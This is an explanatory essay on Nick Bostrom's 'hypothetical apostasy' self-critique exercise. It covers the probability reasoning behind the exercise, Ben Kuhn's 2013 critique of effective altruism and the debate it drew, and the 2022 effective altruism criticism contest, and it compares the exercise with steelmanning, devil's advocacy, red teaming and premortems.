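# Hypothetical apostasy: Nick Bostrom's self-critique exercise and its use on beliefs about AI risk

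## The exercise Bostrom proposed in 2009

A hypothetical apostasy is a text in which someone argues against their own cherished view as if they had abandoned it. Apostasy usually means giving up a religion, but here the writer only pretends to give up the view and may still hold it afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, proposed the exercise on the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 February 2009. It is related to devil's advocacy (arguing for a position one does not hold in order to test the opposing one) and steelmanning (restating an opponent's argument in its strongest form before answering it), but its target is the writer's own view.

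*Write your hypothetical apostasy* (Bostrom, February 2009) begins with a person who has long promoted some view, whether in politics, in religion, or for any other "cause" or "-ism". They defend the view when critics object, find most objections easy to refute, and grow more confident with each success. The view may have been their best understanding of the topic when they adopted it, but they have never checked it against all they have learned since. They still think of themselves as open-minded, although Bostrom writes that their brain "has stopped looking and listening for alternatives".

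Bostrom does not spell out why easy refutations are poor evidence, but the reason can be put in terms of probability. Refuting an objection supports a view only to the extent that the defender would have been less likely to succeed if the view were false. Suppose a practised defender finds a satisfying reply to 95 per cent of objections if the view is true, and to 90 per cent if it is false. After one successful reply, someone who was 80 per cent confident should become about 81 per cent confident. A person who treats every successful reply as strong confirmation will raise their confidence much more than that.

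### The instructions

Bostrom presents the exercise as a debiasing technique "one might try" and cites no evidence that it works. The instructions fill two short paragraphs. He states his reason for only one instruction, the one about the bribe, and leaves readers to infer the others.

The writer begins by remembering that they never have to show the text to anyone. This is probably meant to remove a social risk, since someone who has promoted a view in public may owe friends, a reputation or a salary to it and could lose them by openly admitting doubt. Privacy should also make the writer less tempted to put on a show of open-mindedness for an audience. But if the text stays private, nobody else checks it.

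Next the writer imagines that the world faces destruction and that only this text can save it. Bostrom gives no reason for such extreme stakes, but they seem meant to overcome loyalty. A person devoted to a cause may hold back when arguing against it because arguing well feels like a small betrayal, but holding back is a worse betrayal if the world depends on the argument. The more inadequate the jury finds the old view, the better the world's chances, so the writer always has a reason to improve the text. However, the exercise rewards persuading the jury, which a text can do even if it is wrong.

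Bostrom requires the text to be a "one-pager", again without explaining why. A page holds one or two developed arguments, so the writer has to choose the most damaging ones and cannot hide a weak case in a long list of complaints. The limit also makes people more likely to finish the exercise. But on the complex topics Bostrom has in mind, some good objections need more than a page, so the limit favours those that are quick to state.

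Bostrom then adds what he calls "the catch": the jury consists of earlier stages of the writer, such as the writer of a year ago. He does not say why he chose this jury, but it fits the problem he started from, because these jurors hold the view and have already refuted the usual objections to their own satisfaction. For example, a campaigner against nuclear power will not persuade an earlier self by arguing that reactors emit less carbon than coal plants, because the earlier self heard that argument many times and had a reply. The campaigner might succeed with something learned last spring about what happened to coal use after a neighbouring country closed its reactors. The jury pushes the writer towards evidence and experience gained since the view took shape. It also discourages caricature, because the jurors would recognise a distorted version of their own opinion.

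A jury of earlier selves also has a weakness, because the jurors share the writer's blind spots. If the best objection to a view comes from a discipline or way of life the writer has never known, the writer will probably not think of it, and no juror will notice that it is missing.

The jurors also believe that someone has bribed the writer to produce the apostasy. Bostrom says this is so that assurances like "trust me, I am older and know better" will have no effect. The writer must instead turn whatever they have learned into reasons that a suspicious reader can weigh. This rules out the familiar conversion story in which a former believer attributes the old view to youth. The writer may still argue that the view was immature ("juvenile" is one of the charges Bostrom suggests), but only by pointing to faults in the view itself.

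Finally, the writer has to convince the jury that the view is "mistaken or at least seriously incomplete". The second half presumably matters because a cause or an "-ism" combines factual claims, values and priorities. It is rarely entirely false, but it may leave out something that would change what its supporters ought to do. The phrase is also imprecise. A fatal objection, one that would defeat the view if it were correct, clearly meets the standard. A moderate critique accepts the view and asks for improvements within it, which hardly seems enough to convince a jury on which the world depends. Serious incompleteness covers everything between the two, and a writer can drift from one to the other, as Ben Kuhn did when he set out to write an apostasy on effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

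### Confidence before and after

Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh the finished critique against the case for the view, or how to decide how much to change one's confidence. This gap matters because the writer has deliberately argued one side, with an incentive to persuade. The critique's force depends partly on the writer's skill, so a good writer could produce a disturbing critique of a true view.

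A year earlier, Bostrom had described how he thinks beliefs should change. The website Edge had asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about, and Bostrom (2008), in *Everything*, replied that he treats belief as a matter of degree, spreading probability over the different ways the world could be. Before he knows a friend's birthday, he gives 11 August a chance of about 1 in 365. When she tells him that is her birthday, the probability rises to nearly 100 per cent. If he later forgets everything except that her birthday is in summer, the probability drops to about 1 per cent. Since he was born knowing almost nothing, he has in this sense changed his mind about almost everything.

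New information can also make a person less certain. Bostrom gives medicine as an example. Over several years, and without writing an apostasy, he became "moderately more uncertain" about the benefits of medical treatment, nutritional supplements and much conventional health advice. He had read papers that questioned the standard methods of medical studies. When he looked up the research behind exciting news reports, he usually found a mixture of positive, negative and null results. A health economist friend had also argued that medicine does little good at the margin.

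Bostrom wrote that his beliefs on large questions typically move in small steps. Ideally, these steps should approximate a random walk, like share prices, so that he could not predict the direction of the next one. If he expected to be more confident in a year, he could raise his confidence now.

That principle supplies part of what the 2009 instructions lack. Let H be the view and E the event that the writer finds a serious objection they had not considered before. Probability theory then requires that

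P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

Suppose the writer is 80 per cent confident in the view, sees a 30 per cent chance of finding such an objection, and would fall to 60 per cent confidence on finding it. For the equation to hold, an honest search that turns up nothing must raise their confidence to about 89 per cent. So a person who writes a hypothetical apostasy should not expect, on average, to end up less convinced. The rise to 89 per cent is justified only if the attempt was serious, which is hard for the writer to judge.

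The Edge answer also helps explain the bribe. Bostrom wrote there that he would defer to his future self if he thought that self better informed and at least as rational, and that he should perhaps always defer to people who know more than he does, provided they are unbiased and honest. A jury of earlier selves would therefore have good reason to take the older writer's word. The supposed bribe removes that reason, since the jurors can no longer assume the writer is honest. Bostrom does not draw this connection in the 2009 post, but it is consistent with both texts.

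### The blog and its readers

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about bringing beliefs closer to reality despite natural biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. According to its *About* page, it had a few dozen authors, and most of the posts were by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about rationality and artificial intelligence. The blog's opening statement named the Future of Humanity Institute as its sponsor and described one tendency as worse than the ordinary biases: people convince themselves that they have noticed and corrected their biases when they have not. The confident believer in Bostrom's post has this problem. Bostrom had written for the blog since its first days. A hypothetical apostasy deliberately pushes against a bias in the sense he gave the word in a post of 25 November 2006, which LessWrong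 Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* summarises: a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs in some domain in one direction.

Within weeks of Bostrom's post, the group blog Overcoming Bias split. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in early March 2009, according to the EA Forum's history of *LessWrong*, and used his own Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. LessWrong became the main meeting place of the rationalists, people who try to improve how they form beliefs and make decisions. Its readership overlapped with the effective altruism movement, which formed over the following years around the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

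Many people in both communities came to hold strong views about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bostrom did much to spread the concern. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, records that members of the institute had discussed the danger for many years before it became central to their academic research. In 2009, the year of the apostasy post, Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. The apostasy post does not mention AI, but it describes a view on a complex topic that someone has long promoted, and AI risk came to be such a view for many of its readers and for Bostrom.

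### Duty and the point at which people stop

Yudkowsky (2007) had already warned readers of Overcoming Bias about exercises of this kind in *The Meditation on Curiosity*. He describes people who criticise their own beliefs out of duty. They want to *have investigated*, so that they can say their faith is not blind, rather than to investigate. They take up an objection, find a counterargument and stop, then repeat this with a few more objections until they feel they have done their duty. They end by reporting confidence high enough to justify their existing plans and low enough not to look absurd to other rationalists.

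Yudkowsky thinks that only curiosity really cures this, and that nobody can become curious by willing it. As a second-best, he recommends remembering that expected confidence after an inquiry must equal confidence before it, a rule he calls conservation of expected evidence. Someone who is 70 per cent sure should be as ready to drop to 69 as to rise to 71. He also suggests that people who find themselves considering an old argument ask why they are spending attention on it. The likely answer is that they are criticising the belief where it is strong. Later, in *Crisis of Faith* (2008), he advised people to set aside several uninterrupted hours for doubting a long-held belief, and not to hurry through so as to be able to say, "I have doubted, as I was obliged to do."

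Bostrom's format prevents part of this pattern. A dutiful self-critic stops at the counterargument, but a hypothetical apostasy contains no counterarguments, so it leaves the objection unanswered. Yudkowsky observed in *Trying to Try* (2008) that when people set out only to try, almost any effort will persuade them they have tried their hardest. Bostrom's exercise sets a different goal that effort alone doesn't meet, because the writer has to convince a hostile jury.

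The writer only imagines the jury and the stakes, so the writer also decides whether the jurors would have been persuaded. That writer would like to be finished, and nobody can contradict them if the text is private. The page limit also gives them a convenient place to stop. A writer acting from duty can fill the page, judge it a decent attempt, refute it in their head and return to the old view feeling fairer than before.

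Higher stakes, even vividly imagined ones, make the writer want one particular result, and so they don't produce the curiosity that Yudkowsky asks for. In *Crisis of Faith* he wanted a doubt that could destroy a false belief but not a true one, whereas Bostrom's scenario rewards a text that damages the view whether the view is true or false. An apostasy can supply material for such a doubt, but the writer still has to examine that material afterwards without preferring either conclusion.

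In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (2008), Yudkowsky also distinguished desperate effort from extraordinary effort. People who use all their strength, as if their lives were at stake, may lift more weight than usual, but to lift a truck they would need to do something out of the ordinary. In Bostrom's exercise, imagining the end of the world encourages desperate effort. To persuade the jury of earlier selves, the writer needs an argument that those selves had not already answered, so the jury does more than the stakes to address the warning about duty. Writers can also check the finished page by marking every argument to which they already had a reply a year ago, a test that does not depend on how hard they feel they tried.

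## Which objection to write: the effective altruism example

The best-documented attempt at the exercise is by Ben Kuhn, who ran an effective altruism student group at Harvard. In *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn (2013) described himself as a strong believer in the movement and set out to find the strongest arguments he could against it. He posted it on his blog on 2 December 2013 and also on LessWrong, where it drew about 150 comments, some of which persuaded him that he had not written a hypothetical apostasy.

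### Kuhn's charges

The critique depends on a distinction between actually trying to improve the world and pretending to try. Someone who pretends to try feels social pressure to do good and settles on the first idea that comes to mind. Kuhn's example was his own earlier plan to improve the world by writing software to check informal mathematical proofs, which matched the two things he was best at, programming and higher mathematics. Someone who actually tries compares the options and takes the best one, even if it is unpleasant. Kuhn ran the student group because he thought it did a lot of good, although he considered himself a comparatively bad leader and didn't much enjoy leading it.

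Kuhn argued that effective altruists had noticed this distinction but assumed that noticing it was enough. He described much of the movement as "pretending to actually try". Members looked for options that met the movement's standards, then chose the ones they liked. Many gave to the three charities that the evaluator GiveWell rated highest, all of which worked on global health. Kuhn thought GiveWell had picked that field because it had enough data to assess, which doesn't show that giving to it does the most good. Members demanded rigorous evidence about charities but relied on intuition when they chose a career or decided whether to give now or later. Someone who wanted to be a poet could ask the movement's Facebook group for the best utilitarian arguments for writing poetry, and no norm discouraged the question.

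Kuhn also raised deeper objections. He asked why the Gates Foundation had not funded the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell's top charity, which worked in one of the Gates Foundation's main areas. The Gates Foundation also cared about results, had $60 billion behind it, and had probably saved more than six million lives with its vaccine programmes. Kuhn argued that unless effective altruists could explain what they knew that Gates did not, they had little reason to think they had found a bargain. He also compared the movement to communism, another project in which philosophers and then technocrats expected reason and planning to end poverty.

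Kuhn worried most that few members seemed concerned. He called it "a huge red flag" that nobody else inside the movement had written a substantial critique. He wrote that unless the movement solved these problems, it would not help him do more good than he could alone. But he ended by proposing that effective altruists add self-awareness to their existing principles, which he listed as altruism, maximisation, egalitarianism and consequentialism. A reader could accept nearly all of his criticisms and remain an effective altruist.

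### Writing for an audience

Vaniver, a LessWrong user, compared Kuhn's post to a demand for "two Stalins", a phrase for critics of a regime who complain only that it does not go far enough. Vaniver suggested another prompt: imagine looking back in ten years at your advocacy of effective altruism as a huge waste of time, and explain why. Kuhn replied that he had started from that prompt. He had then removed most of the "doom-mongering", meaning claims that the problems would cause the movement to fail, because he found those claims less plausible than the rest and wanted effective altruists to take the post seriously.

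Bostrom's instructions allow a writer to publish the text later, but Kuhn wrote with other effective altruists in mind, so he lost the benefit of privacy before he had finished. Two people read a draft, and he told readers at the start that he was not about to give up on the movement. Friends and colleagues might well want that reassurance, though Bostrom's imaginary jury would have no use for it. Kuhn also cut passages for the sake of his readers, and those passages were the closest to what Bostrom asks writers to produce.

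Publication also helped, because readers supplied objections that Kuhn had left out. He took the "overwhelmingly favorable response" as a sign that his criticism had been of the two-Stalins kind. That is weak evidence, since a community that admires self-criticism might also applaud a severe attack.

### Fatal objections and moderate critiques

Vaniver wanted to keep "nudging", or moderate critique, separate from apostasy, which needs a fatal objection, but granted that nudging probably does more to improve the movement. The same subject can give rise to either. Kuhn complained that effective altruists had made little progress on population ethics, the question of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. They could respond to that complaint by working harder on the question. Vaniver's version supposes that no workable population ethics exists, in which case the movement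 cannot compare its causes and the whole project fails.

Vaniver gave a second pair of examples from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. A nudge would be a suggestion to charge higher fees or advertise more, while an apostasy would be the argument that freezing the dead is probably worthless and that supporters should instead campaign to legalize freezing terminally ill people while they are still alive. The apostasy is more painful for a supporter, and Vaniver thought the pain was part of why it was useful, because a supporter should want to know as soon as possible if it is true.

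Carl Shulman, who said he liked and supported effective altruism, went further and listed speculative ways the movement could do net harm. It might draw idealists away from science and policy in rich countries, where their work would have mattered more in the long run. Charities like the Against Malaria Foundation might increase population growth and lower average income and education, with bad effects on the long-term future. The movement might value different minds wrongly and pursue terrible policies as a result, such as bad trade-offs between humans and ants. It might enter politics and, blinded by ideology, back disastrous measures. Or it might find an extremely important issue but put the public off it through fanaticism, when other institutions would have handled it better.

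If any of these is right on a large enough scale, the movement makes the world worse, even if its members recognize the problems with its Facebook group. Another commenter compared Kuhn's text with an earlier critique written during a real loss of faith in Christianity, which did not suggest ways to improve the religion, and found Kuhn's much weaker.

Michael Vassar, whose remarks had inspired several of the arguments, disagreed that Kuhn had missed the movement's weak points. He called the post an effective list of them and wrote that effective altruism "won't do much good" if the problems cannot be fixed. On this reading, Kuhn's charges are moderate unless the faults cannot be fixed, in which case they are fatal. Kuhn thought a sufficiently introspective movement could probably fix them, but he gave little argument for that.

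Another reader agreed with much of the critique but said that none of it, even if correct, would be fatal to effective altruism, and that a fatal objection would have to rely on false claims. A believer who is sure of this in advance has no reason to look for a fatal objection. But the remark also raises a difficulty for the exercise, because the most damaging objections may be the ones a writer finds hardest to believe.

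### Severity and plausibility

Kuhn replied to Shulman that he had understood a hypothetical apostasy as the best critique, not the fiercest. He ranked objections by "badness times plausibility", meaning the damage an objection would do if correct, multiplied by how likely it is to be correct. He admitted that he might have unconsciously favoured problems that a change of direction could solve. Another commenter accepted Kuhn's rule but wrote that it ranked Shulman's objections above Kuhn's, because they were far more damaging and almost as likely to be true.

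Vaniver proposed ranking objections by severity alone, because people can unknowingly shift their estimate of plausibility far more easily than their estimate of severity. For example, a utilitarian may treat a gap in utilitarianism as a detail for someone else to work out, but a similar gap in a rival theory as a refutation. The severity is clear enough in both cases, and the bias enters when the utilitarian judges how likely it is that someone can fill the gap.

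For example, suppose objection A has a severity of 100 and a felt plausibility of 2 per cent, while objection B has a severity of 10 and a felt plausibility of 40 per cent. Kuhn's rule gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 4, so the writer chooses B. But if A's true plausibility is 10 per cent, A should have scored 10, which B could match only if it were certain to be correct. A loyal believer could easily underestimate A's plausibility by eight percentage points and so choose the wrong objection. The same error in B's plausibility would change its score by less than one point.

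Ranking by severity alone would pick A even if its plausibility were one in a billion. A user called Jiro objected that the rule invites Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to repay him the next day by magic. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that the expected gain still exceeds the loss. Jiro pointed out that Vaniver's rule is even easier to exploit, because the mugger has to offer enough to make up for the tiny probability, while under a rule that ignores plausibility the damage only has to be large. Vaniver replied that this was one reason for calling the argument only "moderately strong".

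Pascal's mugging is a weaker objection to a rule for choosing what to write than to a rule for choosing what to do. Someone who writes up a far-fetched objection can still reject it afterward, whereas Pascal acts on the mugger's claim and loses his wallet. But the writer has used an afternoon and learned nothing. Someone who ranks objections strictly by severity might write a page arguing that a demon punishes all charitable giving, since few objections to effective altruism would be more damaging if true.

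A user called Strange7 offered a compromise, which was to keep plausibility in the calculation but try to estimate it pessimistically. In the example, the writer might ask how plausible a well-informed opponent would consider each objection, and so raise A from 2 to 8 per cent and B from 40 to 60 per cent. A then wins by 8 to 6. Pessimism helps A more because a low estimate has more room to grow. The demon stays near zero however pessimistic the writer is. Another user, christopherj, made a similar suggestion, and added that a writer could instead ignore plausibility at first and check later whether the objections that feel very implausible really are.

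Vaniver also recommended listing every question whose answer could defeat the view and considering them together. If a view faces five independent fatal objections, each with a 4 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent. A believer who dismisses them one at a time may never notice this combined chance. It would be lower if the objections tended to be right or wrong together.

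### When the refutation is wrong

A user called Ratcourse answered Kuhn's rule by linking to a paper about estimating the risk of catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. To get the actual probability of the catastrophe, X, a reader has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

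P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic error rate for scientific papers. They cite a statistical model of biomedical journals which implies that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. A paper can also be badly wrong without being retracted. They also describe a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed an important flaw in the argument that it was safe.

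The same formula applies to an objection that a believer has refuted. Let X now mean that the objection is correct, and suppose the believer's refutation, if sound, leaves it a 1 per cent chance. The believer is 90 per cent sure of the refutation, and thinks the objection has a 50 per cent chance if the refutation fails. Then

P(X) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.059.

The objection's plausibility is 5.9 per cent, nearly six times what the refutation implied, and most of it comes from the chance that the refutation is wrong.

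Ord and colleagues stress that the correction matters most when the original estimate is very low. If the writer treats the felt plausibilities as conditional on sound reasoning and uses the same 90 and 50 per cent, A rises from 2 to 6.8 per cent, while B rises only from 40 to 41. Their scores become 6.8 and 4.1, which reverses the ranking. Kuhn's rule can therefore favour the severe objection if the writer allows for their own mistakes.

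The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent, which is also the hardest figure to justify. An objection can still be false when its refutation fails. If the objection had only a 5 per cent chance of being true in that case, its overall plausibility in the first calculation would be 1.4 per cent instead of 5.9. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what this number should be, and a biased writer can skew it as easily as a single guess at the overall plausibility. To use the formula, the writer does at least have to estimate how often their confident refutations turn out to be wrong, and past experience can help with that.

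Their paper also suggests a reason to exclude the demon. Some critics worried that the argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. By the same reasoning, a demon who punishes charity is no more likely than one who rewards it. Shulman's objections are speculative, but most of them describe how the harm would happen.

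### What became of the name

Diego Caleiro, who supported effective altruism and ran a related organisation, replied to Kuhn at length and also called his reply an apostasy. He argued that pretending to try is probably good for the movement, because the movement needs a community that welcomes people who are not always at their most effective. Caleiro was not sure he held this view, but wanted to make it public. His text defended effective altruists against a critic, which is the reverse of Bostrom's exercise.

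Kuhn noticed the change in meaning. He conceded to Vaniver that his own post should not carry the name, citing Caleiro's usage, Vaniver's argument and the friendly reception. Vaniver advised him to add a disclaimer or publish the deleted doom-mongering as a separate article. Kuhn added a note to the LessWrong version saying that the post "didn't quite come out as a hypothetical apostasy" and that he had decided more plausible, moderate criticisms would be more productive.

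Seven years later Kuhn wrote that he had found the exercise useful but that his criticisms had not stood up well. He thought Jacob Steinhardt, who responded with his own critique, had identified more lasting problems, such as overconfident claims based on too little background research. By his own later account, Kuhn had overrated the plausibility of moderate objections, which is a different error from the one Vaniver had warned about, where believers underrate the plausibility of severe objections.

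## Self-criticism compared with steelmanning and red teaming

Kuhn softened his critique because he expected effective altruists to read it. Other methods of criticism have different audiences. In devil's advocacy, someone usually argues against a position in front of the people who hold it. A writer who steelmans an argument is preparing to answer it. In red teaming, an organisation assigns people to look for faults in a plan, argument or system. In a premortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the people behind a plan imagine that it has failed and explain why.

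| Method | Who writes or speaks | Whose view they attack | Whom they must convince | Does a reply follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical apostasy | Someone who holds the view | Their own | An imagined jury of their earlier selves | No |
| Devil's advocacy | A volunteer or an assigned member | Usually their group's | The group | Usually |
| Steelmanning | Someone who rejects the argument | Often their own, by restating an opponent's case | The opponent, that the restatement is fair | Yes, from the same writer |
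| Red teaming | Assigned critics, often outsiders | That of whoever made the plan | Whoever can change the plan | Usually |
| Premortem | The team behind the plan | Their own | Each other | Usually, as changes to the plan |

Someone who steelmans an argument knows they will have to answer it, so they have a reason to choose one they can beat. A hypothetical apostasy removes that reason because it ends with the objection.

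The premortem is the method most similar to hypothetical apostasy. It assumes that the failure has already happened, so people don't have to argue about whether it could. Vaniver suggested a premortem, without calling it that, when he proposed that Kuhn imagine looking back on his advocacy as a huge waste of time. But a team that lists reasons for failure will normally go on to fix them, so a premortem tends to produce moderate critiques. It also suits plans better than beliefs, because people can see when a plan fails, while a false belief may never cause an event that anyone notices.

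### Whether the idea was new

One LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom had only renamed devil's advocacy. The one difference the reader saw was that the same person argues both sides. The reader added that people already do this when they say "let me play devil's advocate for a moment" about views they have just endorsed.

Even the extreme stakes had a precedent in Marc Stiegler's novel *David's Sling*, which came out about twenty years before Bostrom's post. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Against Devils Advocacy* quoted the novel's advice that readers who want to know how emotionally entangled they are with a point of view should defend an opposing one, "believing your life depends upon it".

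The objection is largely right. Bostrom still adds the jury of earlier selves and the supposed bribe, which together set a standard that ordinary devil's advocacy lacks. A devil's advocate can stop after saying something clever, but Bostrom's writer needs an argument that a suspicious believer would accept. If the exercise is a form of devil's advocacy, though, the existing criticisms of devil's advocacy also apply to it.

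Yudkowsky had made one of these eight months earlier, in *Against Devil's Advocacy* (June 2008). When he was a child, his father taught him about scepticism with the hypothesis that there is a foot-wide chocolate cake in the asteroid belt. Nobody could easily disprove this, but there were no good arguments for it. Yudkowsky immediately thought of the argument that, since the cake is a classic example of a bad hypothesis, someone who invents a time machine will surely put one there as a prank. He concluded that his mind could produce an argument for anything on request, and that doing so was different from thinking.

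Yudkowsky granted that devil's advocacy may help students who have never looked for arguments on both sides, but he argued that more sophisticated people will unconsciously avoid the arguments that make them nervous. Someone with a real doubt doesn't need to play a role. Yudkowsky could easily argue that smarter-than-human intelligence would arrive in ten years or in fifty, because he didn't know which was right, but he couldn't argue effectively that no mind can be much stronger than a human one, because he didn't believe it. He advised anyone who wanted to hear that case to find a person who believed it.

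In the *Seq Rerun* thread, a reader asked how Yudkowsky could know he couldn't argue for something without honestly trying first. The reader imagined a major donor threatening to withdraw support unless Yudkowsky did his best to refute his own position, and asked whether he would turn down the money and tell the donor to find a real believer. Another reader answered that a real believer with the same skills and information should produce the better argument.

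Bostrom's jury handles the chocolate cake example, since an earlier self would not be persuaded by a story about a time-travelling prankster. It handles avoidance less well, because the writer can still leave out the arguments that make them nervous, and those would probably be the most likely to persuade the jury. In a note added to his essay, Yudkowsky acknowledged a reader's point, which he had not considered, that devil's advocacy matters mainly as a group activity.

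### Paying for criticism

Effective altruists tried the group version in 2022. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) invited anyone, inside or outside the movement, to submit criticism of the movement's ideas, organisations or practices by 1 September. They thought that good criticism was in short supply, partly because checking someone else's facts brings little recognition. They also argued that charities need criticism more than companies do, because a company that fails to make a profit eventually closes, while a charity can keep raising money whether or not it achieves anything.

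The contest's organizers set aside $100,000 for prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and offered a further $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement. Judges were asked to consider how much an entry had changed their minds about something important. This resembles Bostrom's test, except that the ten judges were real and could disagree with the writer about whether an argument worked. At least two judges would read each entry, and none could veto a winner.

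Some of the rules addressed weaknesses of a private apostasy. Entrants were supposed to check whether anyone had already answered their argument. They could restate outside criticisms in their strongest form, ideally with an expert from outside the movement. This might reveal objections that no member would think of. Red teamers could argue against something they believed as long as they said so. Entrants could also win by checking a claim and finding it correct, whereas a hypothetical apostasy must conclude against the view.

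Entrants could stay anonymous, but by entering a public contest they gave up some of the privacy that Bostrom offers. *Doing EA Better*, an essay that a group of effective altruists published anonymously in 2023, shows why privacy matters. It says that many members of the community probably agreed with much of its criticism but had kept quiet because they risked losing their careers, their access to the community and future funding.

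The contest drew 341 entries, and the organisers awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Nobody received the extra $100,000. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two pieces, one of which rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised how it handled uncertainty. Bates was impressed with GiveWell's work overall, and the judges were not sure that its recommended charities should change. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for questioning central assumptions of an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Lukas Gloor won the same amount for a new approach to population ethics, the subject on which Kuhn had complained of slow progress. None of these three winners presented a fatal objection to effective altruism, though they all challenged serious work.

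Michael Nielsen, one of the runners-up, used the term "EA judo" for the reply that a critic who shows effective altruists to be ineffective has only helped them become more effective. This reply reduces a fatal objection to a moderate critique. Nielsen also suggested a second panel of judges who strongly oppose effective altruism. One of the contest's judges agreed that it had missed important kinds of criticism. The judge noted that the movement's loudest online critics had not taken part, and people who want effective altruism to disappear have little reason to help improve it.

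The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, funded the contest. One entry argued that the movement's reliance on very rich donors, and on Bankman-Fried in particular, had created unacknowledged conflicts of interest. It won no prize, although a judge later listed it among the entries worth reading and called the risk important. A reader on the EA Forum wanted a harsher piece on why effective altruists showed so little interest in how Bankman-Fried had made his fortune. FTX collapsed in November 2022, about a month after the results, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

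This looks worse for the judges in hindsight than it was, because the entry did not predict a fraud and some of the 341 criticisms were bound to concern whatever went wrong next. Still, the harsher question went largely unexplored, even though the organisers had offered a large reward for severe criticism. Members could have asked it in a private apostasy without offending a donor, but nobody else would have learned the answer.

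### Which criticism a community welcomes

Before the results came out, critics were arguing about what the contest would reward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but worried that people would later assume someone had dealt with the more fundamental questions. A commenter quoted in Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022) compared the contest to one in which the Catholic Church asks for essays on its sins, defines sin by the teachings of Jesus and appoints cardinals as judges, so that people who doubt the teachings would not bother to enter.

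Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had argued nearly the opposite in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), the essay to which that commenter was replying. He thought that effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism and that people became defensive when criticism was specific. On the effective altruists' forum, a careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50 upvotes, while an attack on development aid guided by randomised trials got 389, then the sixth-highest total ever.

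His example came from his own profession. A psychiatrist at a conference will cheerfully agree that the field is racist and ignores the harm done by capitalism, because this criticism is aimed at nobody in particular and requires little beyond agreement. The same psychiatrist may take offence at being asked why they prescribe esketamine for treatment-resistant depression instead of ordinary ketamine. That question implies that they are failing patients and should learn about an unfamiliar drug.

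Alexander compared two criticisms of effective altruism in the same way. One was that the movement was too individualistic and relied too much on abstract reasoning. The other was that a major funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent money on criminal justice reform that would have done more good in its other programmes. He could have predicted the first criticism's conclusion, but not the second's. The second also damaged the reputations of people he could name and had an obvious practical consequence. It led to a long argument about whether it was fair and whether its arithmetic was right.

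If Alexander is right, how much a criticism hurts depends more on how specific it is than on how severe it is. A person who promotes a charity, for example, may find it easier to write that all philanthropy reflects Western assumptions than that a particular programme failed and they kept recommending it. Someone writing a hypothetical apostasy could therefore condemn their whole view in terms so general that neither they nor their friends would mind. The exercise would then lack the pain that Vaniver saw as part of its value.

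But specific criticism rarely defeats a view by itself. Alexander answered that it accumulates. He compared it to the small error in Newton's predictions for Mercury's orbit, which physicists could explain only after Einstein replaced the theory, and suggested that a hundred complaints like the one about criminal justice might reveal a broader failure. Several readers replied that Einstein had worked mainly from thought experiments, such as imagining chasing a light wave, rather than starting from Mercury, and had used the measurements to persuade others. Their account suggests that a writer may find a fatal objection through a general suspicion but need specific facts to convince a jury.

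A reviewer's essay on a failed development project had prompted Alexander's piece. The reviewer added that general criticisms often rest on specific failures that experts know about and outsiders do not. For example, "pay attention to culture" may remind an expert of a dozen ruined projects. Alexander agreed. He also conceded that some broad objections to effective altruism are good, such as that aid can prop up corrupt governments, but noted that members had discussed them many times. Specific criticisms are more likely to be new because there are so many details to criticise. Novelty matters in Bostrom's exercise because the jurors have already heard the familiar objections.

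Alexander also defended the right to ask for a limited kind of criticism. A new pastor who asks whether the sermons are audible need not welcome the reply that God does not exist, provided the pastor has thought about that question responsibly at some other time. Writing a hypothetical apostasy could be a way to think about such fundamental questions. The contest was mostly suited to narrower criticism, like feedback on the sermons.

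### Experiments on parts of the exercise

Psychologists and economists have tested several things the exercise asks people to do. None of the experiments below had anyone write a complete hypothetical apostasy, so each is evidence for or against a single instruction.

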